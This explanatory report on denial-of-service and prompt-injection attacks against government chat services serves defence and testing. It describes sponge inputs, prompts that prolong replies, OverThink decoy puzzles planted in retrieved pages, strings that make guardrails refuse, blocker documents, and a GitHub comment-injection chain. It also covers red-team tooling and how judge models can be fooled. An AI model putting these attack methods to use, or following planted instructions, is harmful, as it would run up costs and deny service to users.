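Research on these inputs began in 2020 with "sponge examples", which are designed to make a model use more time and energy. In one test, researchers attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing its internals. Their program sent a pool of 500 inputs, each 50 characters long, measured the response times and used the slowest inputs to produce the next pool. Over 50 rounds, the longest response time rose from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

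Odd strings of characters split into more tokens than ordinary words do, and a 50-character input sometimes produced a translation thousands of characters long. The experiments took about 200,000 queries, so a rate limit would have made the search for these inputs much slower, but it would not have stopped anyone from using them afterwards, because each one works in a single request. The researchers suggested measuring how much computation ordinary inputs use and cutting off any request that uses far more.

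### Prompts that prolong a reply

Sponge examples work less reliably on chat models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried them on Samantha, a small open chat model, in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, and its replies were no longer than usual. Their own attack, Engorgio, makes the model unlikely to produce the token that ends a reply. Software uses the model's internal values to find a short, mostly meaningless string, 32 tokens by default, after which the model tends not to stop.

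This requires a copy of the model, so the team tested 13 open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Outputs were roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal and usually ran to the length limit, so the limit determines the damage. When the limit for Samantha was 4,096 tokens, prompt and reply together averaged 314 tokens for ordinary prompts and 3,952 for Engorgio prompts, nearly 13 times as many. With a limit of 1,024, the averages were 232 and 944, a factor of four. If the limit were near the length of an ordinary reply, the attack could add almost no length.

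*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker doesn't need a copy of the model. In its attack, AutoDoS, an AI model expands a simple question into many sub-questions, and the prompt asks for a detailed answer to each. The prompt also mentions a low word count to make the request look modest, but its other instructions lead the target model to ignore it. The team tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-4o. Replies typically reached the length limit, which was 16,384 tokens for the GPT models and 8,192 for most others. Prompts written for one model usually worked on others, though one drew only 10 tokens from GPT-4o mini.

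At $10 per million output tokens, a reply of 16,384 tokens costs the operator 16 cents. Capping replies at 1,000 tokens limits that to 1 cent. The carer's question cost 2 cents, including 0.4 cents for the reply, so a capped attack on the same service would cost 2.6 cents, which gives an attacker little advantage over sending ordinary questions.

### Whether other users have to wait

AutoDoS slowed a simulated server more than 250-fold on one measure, and a user's total time rose from 15 seconds to 277. Dong and colleagues ran Engorgio against their own rented cloud server and found that a single attacker among ten users lengthened the queue considerably.

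Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that hostile requests barely slowed replies to other users on vLLM. With half to three-quarters of the requests in their test hostile, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of a reply and about 7% longer for each later token. vLLM uses continuous batching, which means that it starts a waiting request as soon as any other request finishes. A very long reply therefore takes up one place in the batch but doesn't hold up the other requests.

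This protection works only when the server has free places and free memory. Once the attacker's requests fill every place, people have to queue, as in the earlier example with 50 places. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack on memory. It sends requests that produce long replies until the key-value cache is nearly full, so the next request in the queue cannot start and everyone behind it waits. Small extra requests then force the server to keep removing unfinished work from memory and restoring it later. The attack made the wait for a first token 75 to 742 times as long as normal.

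The attacker can estimate how full the memory is without access to the server, by timing how quickly tokens arrive in their own replies. A short output cap should make this attack harder because each request takes up less memory. An attacker with enough accounts could still fill the cache. An agency that rents its model depends on the supplier to prevent this.

### OverThink: a puzzle hidden in a retrieved page

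Limiting a model's work by limiting the length of the visible reply is harder with reasoning models, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppliers often hide these reasoning tokens from users but charge for them as output. A two-sentence answer may therefore come with thousands of hidden tokens.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, used indirect prompt injection to increase this hidden work. The attacker never talks to the chat service and instead plants a decoy problem in a page or document that the service will retrieve:

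1. The attacker chooses a problem with many small steps that a model can check. Sudoku puzzles took three models an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took only 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models go back and correct themselves more when they can verify each step.
2. Another model writes variations on the problem, and the attacker keeps those that cause the most reasoning.
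3. The attacker adds wording that gives the model a plausible reason to solve the problem but leaves little or no trace of it in the answer. Without a reason, models tend to ignore the problem.
4. A user asks an ordinary question, the service retrieves the page, and the model solves the decoy before it answers.

In one example, a user asked when the first human landed on Mars. The model's reasoning rose from 384 to 10,624 tokens, and the model still correctly answered that nobody has landed there.

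The researchers tested nine models. The table gives results for eight of them on FreshQA, a set of factual questions that the models answered using Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, normal page | Reasoning tokens, page with decoy | Accuracy, normal page | Accuracy, page with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 960 | 10,590 | 73% | 70% |
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 76% | 72% |
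| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 84% | 80% |
| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 89% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 560 | 2,180 | 88% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 78% | 83% |

The largest increase in the study was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD, a set of easier questions. The decoy took about as many tokens there as on FreshQA, but o1 normally needed only 160 tokens for a SQuAD question, so the ratio was higher. The bill would rise by a smaller factor. An extra 7,280 reasoning tokens would add 7.3 cents to the carer's 2-cent question, making it about 4.6 times as expensive.

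Per-user rate limits don't stop this attack, because every request comes from an honest user. Checking the answers would also reveal little wrong with them. Three guardrails, including Llama Guard, flagged none of the decoys. Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o remove irrelevant text from the retrieved material. When the attacker had related the decoy to the page's subject, this largely eliminated the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell by roughly half because the filter also removed information the model needed. With a generic decoy, the extra reasoning remained and none of the answers were correct.

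An output cap limits the cost, but if it includes reasoning tokens, the model can use them all up on the decoy and give the carer an incomplete or empty answer. A separate limit on reasoning is better, as long as the model can still answer within it. Some suppliers let operators choose a level of reasoning effort. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the right level from the user's question alone, because a retrieved page could otherwise trick the system into choosing a more expensive one.

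Staff assistants are more exposed to this than a service that retrieves only official pages, because a stranger can send one email or consultation response that a model processes many times.

Newer models have not become more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7. The researchers also hid decoys in files that coding assistants read. OpenCode, an open-source assistant running Kimi K2.6, used up to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens as normal, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, used up to 2.8 times as many. All of the resulting programs still passed their tests, so a developer who checked only the test results would not have noticed the attack.

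### Other attacks on reasoning models

An attacker can also prolong a model's reasoning by typing a problem directly into the chat box. *ThinkTrap* (2025) reports that an attack on commercial models could cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal with fewer than ten requests a minute. Kumar and colleagues point out that ThinkTrap has to query its target repeatedly to find a good prompt, which is slow and leaves a pattern that an operator could detect.

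*ReasoningBomb* (2026) avoids much of this by developing prompts on the attacker's own models before using them elsewhere. It targets services that charge a fixed fee, and its prompts comply with content rules and rate limits. However, it increased reasoning by only about 10% when Kumar and colleagues tested it on o1. They were comparing it with their own attack, and it may work better on other models.

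*Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes a program that introduces logical flaws into problems, so that the model keeps trying and failing to solve them. Inputs developed on a small open model also worked on large commercial ones. Kumar and colleagues argue that such inputs are visibly mangled and a consistency check would catch them. That may be true of maths problems, but a benefits service also receives contradictory questions from people confused about the rules.

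*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes software that searches for a prefix that makes a model begin its reply with a short expression of doubt and return to it later, so that it keeps reconsidering. On a set of school maths problems, replies became up to 31.5 times as long when the attacker had a copy of the model, and up to 18.5 times as long when the attacker could only send it queries.

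### Turning a guardrail against its users

Some attacks block users instead of slowing the service down. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short strings that make a guardrail classify harmless requests as unsafe. Using a copy of Meta's Llama Guard 3 guardrail, they found strings of about 30 characters that blocked more than 97% of legitimate requests. These strings need not contain an obviously harmful instruction, so someone reading the request might take them for a typing error.

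The attack was much weaker against GPT-4o, which refuses requests through its own safety training. The researchers could only send queries to this model, and it refused no more than 16% of requests. Strings developed for Llama Guard 3 blocked 66% of requests on Llama Guard 2 but less than 1% on GPT-4o. Two existing defences reduced the attack's success, but they also made the guardrail miss most of the unsafe requests.

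The attacker has to insert such a string into other people's requests. The study assumes that the attacker has altered a prompt template on the user's computer, for example through phishing or a software flaw. A public chat service usually keeps its template on the server, and an attacker who could change it there could probably shut the service down anyway. A string planted in an uploaded letter might also work if the guardrail checks the letter together with the question, but the study did not test this.

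No one appears to have published a retest of this attack on later guardrails. In the study, newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable than the original, so an agency should not assume an update has fixed the problem.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a different weakness in guardrails that use a language model to reason about safety. Text planted in a web page or document can make such a guardrail produce a very long analysis. The guardrails used 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal, and delays were up to 148 times as long. If several assistants share one guardrail, a single document can slow them all. The operator also has to decide whether the service should let messages through unchecked when the guardrail runs out of time, which would let attackers bypass it, or reject them, which would block users.

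An attacker can make a service refuse a question without involving a guardrail. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker" documents, each designed to make a service that retrieves it decline to answer a particular question. The model might reply that it lacks enough information or that an answer would be unsafe. Someone asking about an allowance would take this for a gap in the official guidance. The attacker would still need a way to add the document to the search index.

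### Using up a code tool's processor, memory or disk

Some models can write a program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. This is useful for analysing a spreadsheet, but a user can also ask for a program that never finishes or fills the memory.

In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025), who works at the Government Technology Agency of Singapore, tested whether models would comply with requests meant to exhaust the processor, memory or disk. The benchmark, CIRCLE, has 1,260 prompts. Sixty make the request directly, and the other 1,200 add an innocent explanation, such as calibrating a system.

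The seven OpenAI and Google models refused very few of the prompts. GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% and o4-mini 7.1%, the highest rate, but o4-mini also completed the task most often, in 70.2% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit a time limit on 65.1% of the prompts, which suggests that a limit outside the model, rather than the model itself, stopped most of the requests.

The refusal rates don't support Chua's conclusion that innocent explanations weaken models' defences. o4-mini refused 7.4% of the disguised prompts and almost none of the direct ones. The results for time limits are mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached the time limit more often on disguised prompts (29.3%) than on direct ones (6.7%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it more often on direct prompts (83.3%) than on disguised ones (64.2%). A language model sorted CIRCLE's results into categories. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026),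 a review of such benchmarks, notes that CIRCLE has a single author and reports no measure of agreement between raters.

CIRCLE also does not show that anyone could cause an outage. Chua kept the tasks within the normal limits of these sandboxes, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory, so a completed task may have done no harm. The cost is clearer, because OpenAI charged about 3 cents for each sandbox session at the time, more than the carer's entire question cost.

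Chua tested suppliers' models, not agency services, so the results do not show which agencies are exposed. GOV.UK Chat takes no actions for its users and has no obvious need for a code tool. The GSA's USAi platform offers code generation, but it is unclear whether it also runs the code. Agencies should check their own configuration, because a developer can switch on a supplier's code tool with a single setting.

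### What still works against a capped, rate-limited service

Miao and colleagues compared two kinds of limit on an emulated service. Their measure of the attack's effect, which they call RR, was 2.2 for ordinary requests and 17.4 under attack. An output cap reduced it to 6.2, removing about three-quarters of the increase. A rate limit for each user reduced it only to 16.4, removing less than a tenth, though a stricter rate limit might have reduced it further.

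Most of the other experiments sent the attack directly to a model. A service like GOV.UK Chat first sorts the question, adds a system prompt and retrieved passages, and may reject anything off topic. A meaningless string that works on a bare model could easily fail there. Readable attacks should fail less often, and generic decoys are designed to work in any page. An agency that rents a closed model is also safer from attacks that require a copy of the model, although some prompts that work on one model also work on another.

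A cap on each reply is not enough for an assistant that uses tools, because one task can involve dozens of model calls. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that return huge tool results, keep adding text to the model's input or cause errors that the assistant repeatedly tries to fix. Each call may stay within its limit while the total number of tokens keeps growing. The paper's defence counts input and output tokens across all calls and limits the total. In the paper's experiments, this contained the attacks and the assistant could still do its normal work.

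*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security for language models, describes fixed resource limits as effective but lists task-adaptive limits and standard tests for these attacks as problems that still need research. Until those exist, an operator can at least record how many reasoning tokens each question uses and which pages the service retrieved for it. If questions about Carer's Allowance normally take 500 reasoning tokens and suddenly take 7,000, the team can look for a recently changed page that the service retrieved for all of them.

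## Testing the assembled service before release

Most of the experiments described so far tested attacks on a model or a small simulation of a service. To find out how well its own chat service withstands attacks, an agency has to attack it before release, with the real filters, documents, limits and tools in place.

OWASP's *AI security testing* describes this work as a series of steps, from setting the scope to retesting the repairs. The table adapts these steps to a government chat service.

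| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: the team lists possible attackers, ways in and harms | Dangerous designs, such as a chatbot that can read every claimant's record | Coding mistakes, and attacks nobody thought of |
| Conventional penetration test: security testers attack the website, server code and accounts | Familiar flaws, such as unchecked history or unsafe HTML | False answers from code that works as intended |
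| Automated attack prompts: software sends thousands of known attacks | Known weaknesses, and how often each attack works | New attacks, and harm that the scoring does not recognise |
| Human red teaming: people try to make the service do harm | Attacks that combine several flaws or depend on the service's purpose | Failures too rare to appear in a few hundred attempts |
| Load and cost tests: software sends many requests, some of them expensive | Queues, errors and bills that grow too fast | Kinds of expensive request that nobody included |
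| Repair: developers look for the cause and remove it | Other places where they made the same mistake | Unrelated flaws |
| Retest: testers repeat the attack and vary it | Repairs that fail or break something else | Attacks unlike the ones they try |

Testing in this order saves work. If a visitor can bypass the guardrail by sending a forged chat history, as at Eurostar, the developers need to fix that before anyone measures how many attacks the guardrail stops. AI tools that review source code can find some of these conventional flaws earlier.

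The threat model determines what the later tests look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises starting from the harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. In the carer's case, one harm is that she gives her bank details to a fraudster. An attacker could cause this with the forged letter, so the testers need to attack the upload function as well as the chat box. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* includes questions for this stage, such as which unauthorised actions a team tests before each release and what limits the volume of requests.

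### Why a test of the model is not enough

A supplier's published attack success rate measures how the model performed in the supplier's own test. The service adds a system prompt, documents, guardrails and perhaps tools, which can make an attack easier or harder. VentureBeat reports that a Claude model withstood 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment, but that attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts when the same model operated a computer screen.

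Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that an attack that works on a model alone may fail against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the filters and databases around the model miss important flaws. In one product they tested, which used AI to process videos, a crafted video file exploited an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and made the server send requests to internal systems. No prompt to the model would have revealed this flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

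OWASP recommends sending attacks through the same interface that real users use, with the production model version, prompts, permissions and filters. Testers may need a higher rate limit than a normal user to finish in reasonable time, and they should record that difference.

To test for indirect injection, OWASP suggests putting hostile text in a document, adding the document to the index in the normal way, and confirming that the service retrieves the text before checking whether the model follows it. Otherwise, an attack success rate of zero might only mean that the model never received the text. For a staff assistant, testers should also query the index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a passage that the user isn't allowed to read, the service fails the test, even if the model then declines to repeat the passage.

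Testing the model separately is still a cheap way to compare suppliers, and it helps developers identify which part of the service caused a failure.

### How the tools send and score attacks

Three free tools cover much of the automated work. One, *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), is a scanner that checks for a catalogue of known weaknesses. Its "generator" connects to the model or service under test. Each "probe" can send thousands of prompts aimed at one weakness, "buffs" reword or encode the prompts, and "detectors" check the replies. The tool then produces a report, which can group failures by OWASP category. Most probes follow a fixed plan, which Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge makes a test brittle, but one uses a model to adapt its attack to the replies.

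Microsoft's PyRIT is better suited to attacks that develop over a conversation. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe how an "orchestrator" can give a second model a goal, send that model's message to the target, and pass the reply back so that the second model can try again. They tested this on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels, and obtained the first four passwords. PyRIT can also test indirect injection by delivering an attack by email or on a web page.

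Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a general framework for testing models. The tester supplies a dataset of inputs and expected results, a "solver" obtains the model's replies, and a "scorer" compares them with the expected results. According to UK AISI's *Scorers*, the built-in scorers range from simple text searches to grading by another model.

Exact checks are best where possible. A tester can put an invented secret in a test record and search the replies for it, or look in the server's log for a forbidden tool call. But a text search finds the secret only in the forms the tester anticipated. In one of the Gandalf attacks, the chatbot spelled out the password with spaces between the letters, so a search for the whole word would have missed it.

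### When another model grades the replies

No text search can recognise every false statement about Carer's Allowance, so testers often use another model to judge the replies. These judging models make mistakes too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by government AI institutes in which a model had to keep a password secret. The model replied in French that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". That was the real password, yet the judging model marked the secret as kept.

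That exercise covered ten languages, and in six of them the judge's ratings differed from people's on more than 5% of replies. The highest rate was 18.9%, for Japanese. The attacks also worked better in some languages than in others. Against one of the two models, 63.7% of injection prompts succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. The models were fairly old, but an agency whose users write in several languages should still test in each language and check the judge's ratings there.

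Automated judges can make a service look weaker or stronger than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found that they did little better than chance on the output of jailbreak attacks. Some attacks appeared successful mainly because they produced so many replies that the judge was bound to flag a few harmless ones. People labeled only replies that an automated judge had already flagged, so the set probably contained more difficult cases than a normal test would. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which checked 270 replies, the judge missed 26 violations that people caught and wrongly flagged 10 harmless replies.

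The judge also reads text that an attacker has influenced, so a reply could contain instructions to give it a good grade. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect guards against this by surrounding the reply with markers containing a random code that the tested model could not have known when it wrote the reply, and by counting only the last grade the judge gives. A tester can also use several judges and take a majority vote. If the tester doesn't choose a judge, Inspect by default has the model under test grade its own replies.

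People should check the replies that the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 replies, and people confirm that 20 of them are successful attacks. They then read 190 of the other 950 replies, or one in five, and find four more. That suggests about 20 successful attacks among all 950, so the best estimate of the total is 40, half of which the judge missed.

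### What a success rate proves

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is:

chance of no successes = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true success rate of attacks is 1%, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is only 4.9%, or about one in twenty. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no more than about 1%, but not that it is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives this upper limit approximately, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

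Running an attack prompt only a few times gives a poor estimate of how often it succeeds. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) ran each garak probe three times per model. A prompt that fails all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%.

The same formula gives the attacker's chances:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. With 392 attempts, the number used in an example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the chance is 98%. Someone using an anonymous chat box could therefore probably find in an afternoon a flaw that a test of 300 attempts had missed.

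Attack success rates are easy to misread because some reports count the share of attempts that succeed, while others count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a 1% rate per attempt becomes about 60% by the second measure if the attacker gets 90 attempts at each goal, although the attack is no better. A test report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made and what they counted as a success.

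Real attempts are rarely independent with a fixed chance of success. Some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating them helps less than the formula predicts. In benchmark results on Schneier on Security, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 7% of the time, but the measured rate was 5.5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each request its own chance of success. Running one test letter 300 times has a similar weakness, because the results apply mostly to that letter.

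### What changes when the attacker adapts

Attackers who adapt succeed more often, because each refusal helps them choose the next attempt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the difference for an assistant that used a 2024 version of Claude. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while developing it. If no attack succeeds in a test, the result therefore puts an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks like the ones tested.

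For this reason, an agency needs skilled people as well as software to attack the service. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. At least some attacks succeeded against every model, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If an agency hires two testers for a week, its results could therefore depend heavily on which two it hires. The competitors knew more about the target than most real attackers would, so the success rates probably overstate the everyday risk.

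People also notice harms that depend on the service's purpose. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an online pharmacy whose chatbot answered from drug fact sheets, much as a benefits service answers from official guidance. Kroll's testers got past the chatbot's input filter and made it give inaccurate information about medicines. The case shows why testers need to know which wrong answers would be dangerous. Kroll sells such tests and does not report how many attempts its testers needed.

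### Load and cost tests

An ordinary load test sends typical requests to find out how many the service can handle. But an attacker can choose requests that take a lot of computation, so a security test should mix normal questions with long letters, requests for very long replies, conversations that never end and documents containing a decoy puzzle. OWASP's *Input threats* lists resource exhaustion alongside prompt injection.

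Take the earlier service that can handle 50 requests at once and normally needs 8 seconds for each. A basic test has four stages:

1. Send five ordinary questions a second for ten minutes and record the normal results.
2. Keep the same rate for another ten minutes, but replace one question in ten with a request that takes 80 seconds.
3. Go back to ordinary questions and measure how long the service takes to recover.
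4. Repeat with other kinds of expensive request, and with more of them, until the service fails.

The test program must keep sending questions at the planned rate even when replies are late. If it waits for each reply before sending the next question, it slows down with the service, and the test doesn't show the queue that would form with real users.

Testers should report results for ordinary questions separately from those for questions that need a lot of computing, because the test measures how the heavy questions affect other users. Averages can hide long waits. If 95 people wait 8 seconds and five wait two minutes, the average is under 14 seconds. Testers therefore report a high percentile, such as the 99th, which is the time within which 99% of replies arrive. They also count errors, including empty or cut-off replies, and use the supplier's token counts to work out the cost per question.

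Recovery can take longer than the attack. After ten minutes of the second stage, about 1,000 people are waiting, and each request takes an average of 15.2 seconds. Once the attack stops, ordinary questions occupy 40 of the 50 places, leaving only ten for the backlog, which takes more than 25 minutes to clear.

At 2 cents a question, half an hour of ordinary questions at this rate costs $180. A team can run longer tests cheaply by replacing the model with a small program that waits for a realistic time and returns text of a realistic length. This tests the server code and the queue but not the supplier's quota or actual speed, so the team also needs a shorter run with the real model. That run should not use a quota shared with other agencies, because it could use up the quota and cause an outage.

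Testers also need to check how the limits affect honest users. For example, they can simulate 20 people asking ordinary questions from one library's internet address and confirm that they all get answers.

### From a finding to a permanent test

Testers usually rate each finding as critical, high, medium or low, according to how much harm it could do and how easily an attacker could cause it. An average success rate is a poor guide to these ratings. CAISI's average of 57% for one set of tasks covered both sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files. OWASP also warns against dismissing a serious outcome just because it is rare in tests.

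Suppose an agency is about to release a benefits chatbot that accepts uploaded letters. It has decided that a high-severity finding blocks the release and that a medium-severity one must be either repaired or accepted by a named official. The following results are invented, but the sequence is realistic.

In the prompt injection test, a letter contains hidden text telling the model to send the reader to an outside address to confirm her bank details. The reply includes the address in 12 of 100 runs. The team rates the severity of this finding as high because the victim could lose money and the attacker only has to post a letter. The team doesn't rate it critical because the attacker has to reach victims one at a time and can't access the agency's records.

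A developer adds a rule that rejects any letter containing the exact sentence from the test. The original letter now fails every time, and the developer marks the flaw as fixed. The tester then writes 30 letters with the same aim in different words and runs each ten times. The new letters work almost as often as the original did before the rule was added, because the model responds to the meaning of a letter and the rule only checks for an exact string of characters.

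The second repair removes the route by limiting what the service takes from a letter to the date, amount and type of benefit. The server rejects any other value. The table compares the repairs.

| Test | Successes before repair | With the exact-phrase rule | With fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original letter, 100 runs | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 reworded letters, 10 runs each | 36 | 35 | 0 |

The last result is weaker evidence than a test with 300 different letters would be. The tester therefore replaces the model that reads letters with code that puts hostile text in every field and confirms that the server rejects it each time. The tester also uploads 100 genuine letters to check that people still get useful answers.

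All of these become a permanent regression test, which the team reruns after every change. The team adds newly worded letters from time to time so that developers don't just tune the service to the old ones. It also investigates every failure instead of rerunning the test until it passes. If an attack still worked once in 1,000 attempts, a run of 300 would catch it only about a quarter of the time, so a rerun would usually pass even though the flaw remained.

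In the second stage of the load test, a single program sending a long request every two seconds is enough to make people who arrive near the end wait more than five minutes. The team rates this finding medium because nobody loses money or data and ordinary search still works. The rating would be high if the service also took applications with a deadline.

The developers cap replies at 1,000 tokens, which take about 20 seconds to generate. As with the earlier 20-second timeout, this leaves an average of 46 requests in progress, and the queue disappears. The token counts confirm that the model stops generating. At the earlier prices, the average cost per question falls from 2.36 cents to 2.06 cents.

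This repair also passes the old test but fails a new one, in which the tester makes one question in five resource-intensive instead of one in ten. The average rises to 52, and the queue starts to grow again. The developers then limit the queue to 60 people and send everyone else to ordinary search. In the next retest, people in the queue wait about 12 seconds before the service starts on their question, new arrivals reach the search page when the queue is full, and the backlog clears about a minute after the attack stops.

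The team adds a five-minute version of the test, which uses the stand-in program, to the regression tests. This version fails if ordinary users wait too long, the search page does not appear, or the service recovers too slowly. The team runs the full test with the real model before each major release.

### When the model, prompt or documents change

A new model can fail against attacks that the old one resisted, even if it is more capable. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often decode disguised text that smaller ones cannot, so an encoded attack that used to be harmless may start to work. The new model may also write longer replies, which changes the load test results. Some suppliers update a model without changing its name, so an agency should choose a fixed version where it can. If the agency changes the model that grades the replies, it should regrade some old replies,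 because a different grader alone could make the results look better.

Changing the system prompt also requires a retest. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat product, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Someone who shortens a prompt to save tokens could remove an instruction that had this effect.

The document index is harder to test because it may change many times a day. GOV.UK Chat adds new and updated pages automatically, so its team could not run the full set of tests after each one. A practical compromise is to run a small set every day and the full set whenever the team adds a new source, lets new people publish or changes how the software splits pages into passages. Longer passages also make every question cost more to answer. OWASP also recommends that testers delete or correct a page and check that the old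 text disappears from the index and any stored copies. Otherwise, the service could keep following a planted instruction after someone has removed it from the website.

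## Using AI to find flaws in government source code

Developers can find some of the flaws that testers look for in a finished chat service by checking its source code before the service is running. In 2026 the UK government began using AI models to search many departments' code for flaws. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published that June by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT), describes the first pilot.

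### The first pilot

For a month, the centre held weekly in-person hackathons with teams from nine government organisations. It gave the teams access to frontier models, the most capable available, and let them build their own tools. Specialists from the NCSC and AISI worked with them.

The teams scanned only public code. The UK government publishes new source code unless it has a specific reason not to. This code had passed checks before publication, so departments could send it to outside model suppliers with little further review.

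Attackers can scan the same code with similar models, and some technology leaders have asked whether departments should stop publishing it. The official guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* attributes most of the risk to the weaknesses themselves and to slow repair. According to the guidance, publishing code helps attackers only modestly, although AI may increase that help.

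The pilot produced 407 findings. The critical ones included flaws that could let an attacker bypass a sign-in, expose data or run code on a government system. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had compensating controls in place. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 a finding.

That figure leaves out staff time, which could cost more. If a specialist paid £50 an hour spent two hours on each of the 407 findings, the checking would cost £40,700, about three times as much as the tokens. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned that AI agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them, so the specialists probably also had to read and reject many reports that are not among the 407.

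### How three teams organised the search

Conventional scanning software compares code with a list of known patterns. It is fast and consistent, but it usually can't show whether a suspicious line matters to the service as a whole. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that models could trace a weakness from one service into another and connect technical details with the service's purpose. The Centre described three methods that teams used.

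One team sent each repository, a project's store of code and its history, through six AI stages: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage read and challenged the previous one's work. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. The agents could not escalate findings themselves. A team member checked every line, reconfirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives.

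Another team first ran conventional scanners, including Gitleaks, which looks for passwords and keys left in code, and Trivy, which looks for software components with known flaws. A model then used the scanners' ranked list of findings as leads while checking the code against standard catalogues of weaknesses. Other agents tried to combine individual findings into a complete attack. Finally, a model checked whether each finding was viable.

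A third team had already audited hundreds of its organisation's services. It turned that experience into five Claude Skills, which are reusable instructions for Anthropic's models, so that different staff could review every repository the same way.

The centre said a human expert stayed involved in anything that mattered across the teams, but it described line-by-line checking only for the six-stage method. Such checks are good at removing false alarms but much less useful for catching missed flaws, because a person who reads only the escalated findings never sees the code the model cleared.

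Public repositories often accept proposed changes from strangers, and a model that scans the code also reads its comments. A hostile contributor could try an indirect prompt injection by adding a comment that falsely says security staff have approved a dangerous function. Running conventional scanners first offers some protection, because they don't take such explanations into account. However, many scanners, including Gitleaks and Semgrep, skip any line with a special "ignore" comment, which a hostile contributor could add. The team therefore has to switch that feature off for code from strangers, and make sure that a model can't discard the scanners' findings without a person seeing them.

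The centre concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model. With a good design, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well, so a small agency may not need the most expensive one.

### A comment that could run code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre published details of one critical flaw, in a repository that supports a key government digital service, which the Centre did not name. The repository was on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss proposed changes, called pull requests. GitHub Actions can automatically test or deploy code when something happens in the repository, using a computer called a runner.

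An attack would have worked like this:

1. An outsider posts a specially structured comment on an open pull request.
2. The comment starts a chain of automated tasks. GitHub has protections for pull requests from unknown contributors, but they do not apply here because a comment started the tasks.
3. The automation copies part of the comment into the settings for a deployment.
4. A later step inserts those settings into a command, and the runner executes the outsider's text as code.
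5. The code can now look for passwords and access tokens that the automation uses, including its GitHub token.

With that token, an attacker might have been able to manipulate pull requests, approve further automated tasks or give an account trusted status. Someone with that much control over a chat service's repository could remove a guardrail or rewrite the system prompt without typing anything into the chat, and the change would affect every user after the next deployment.

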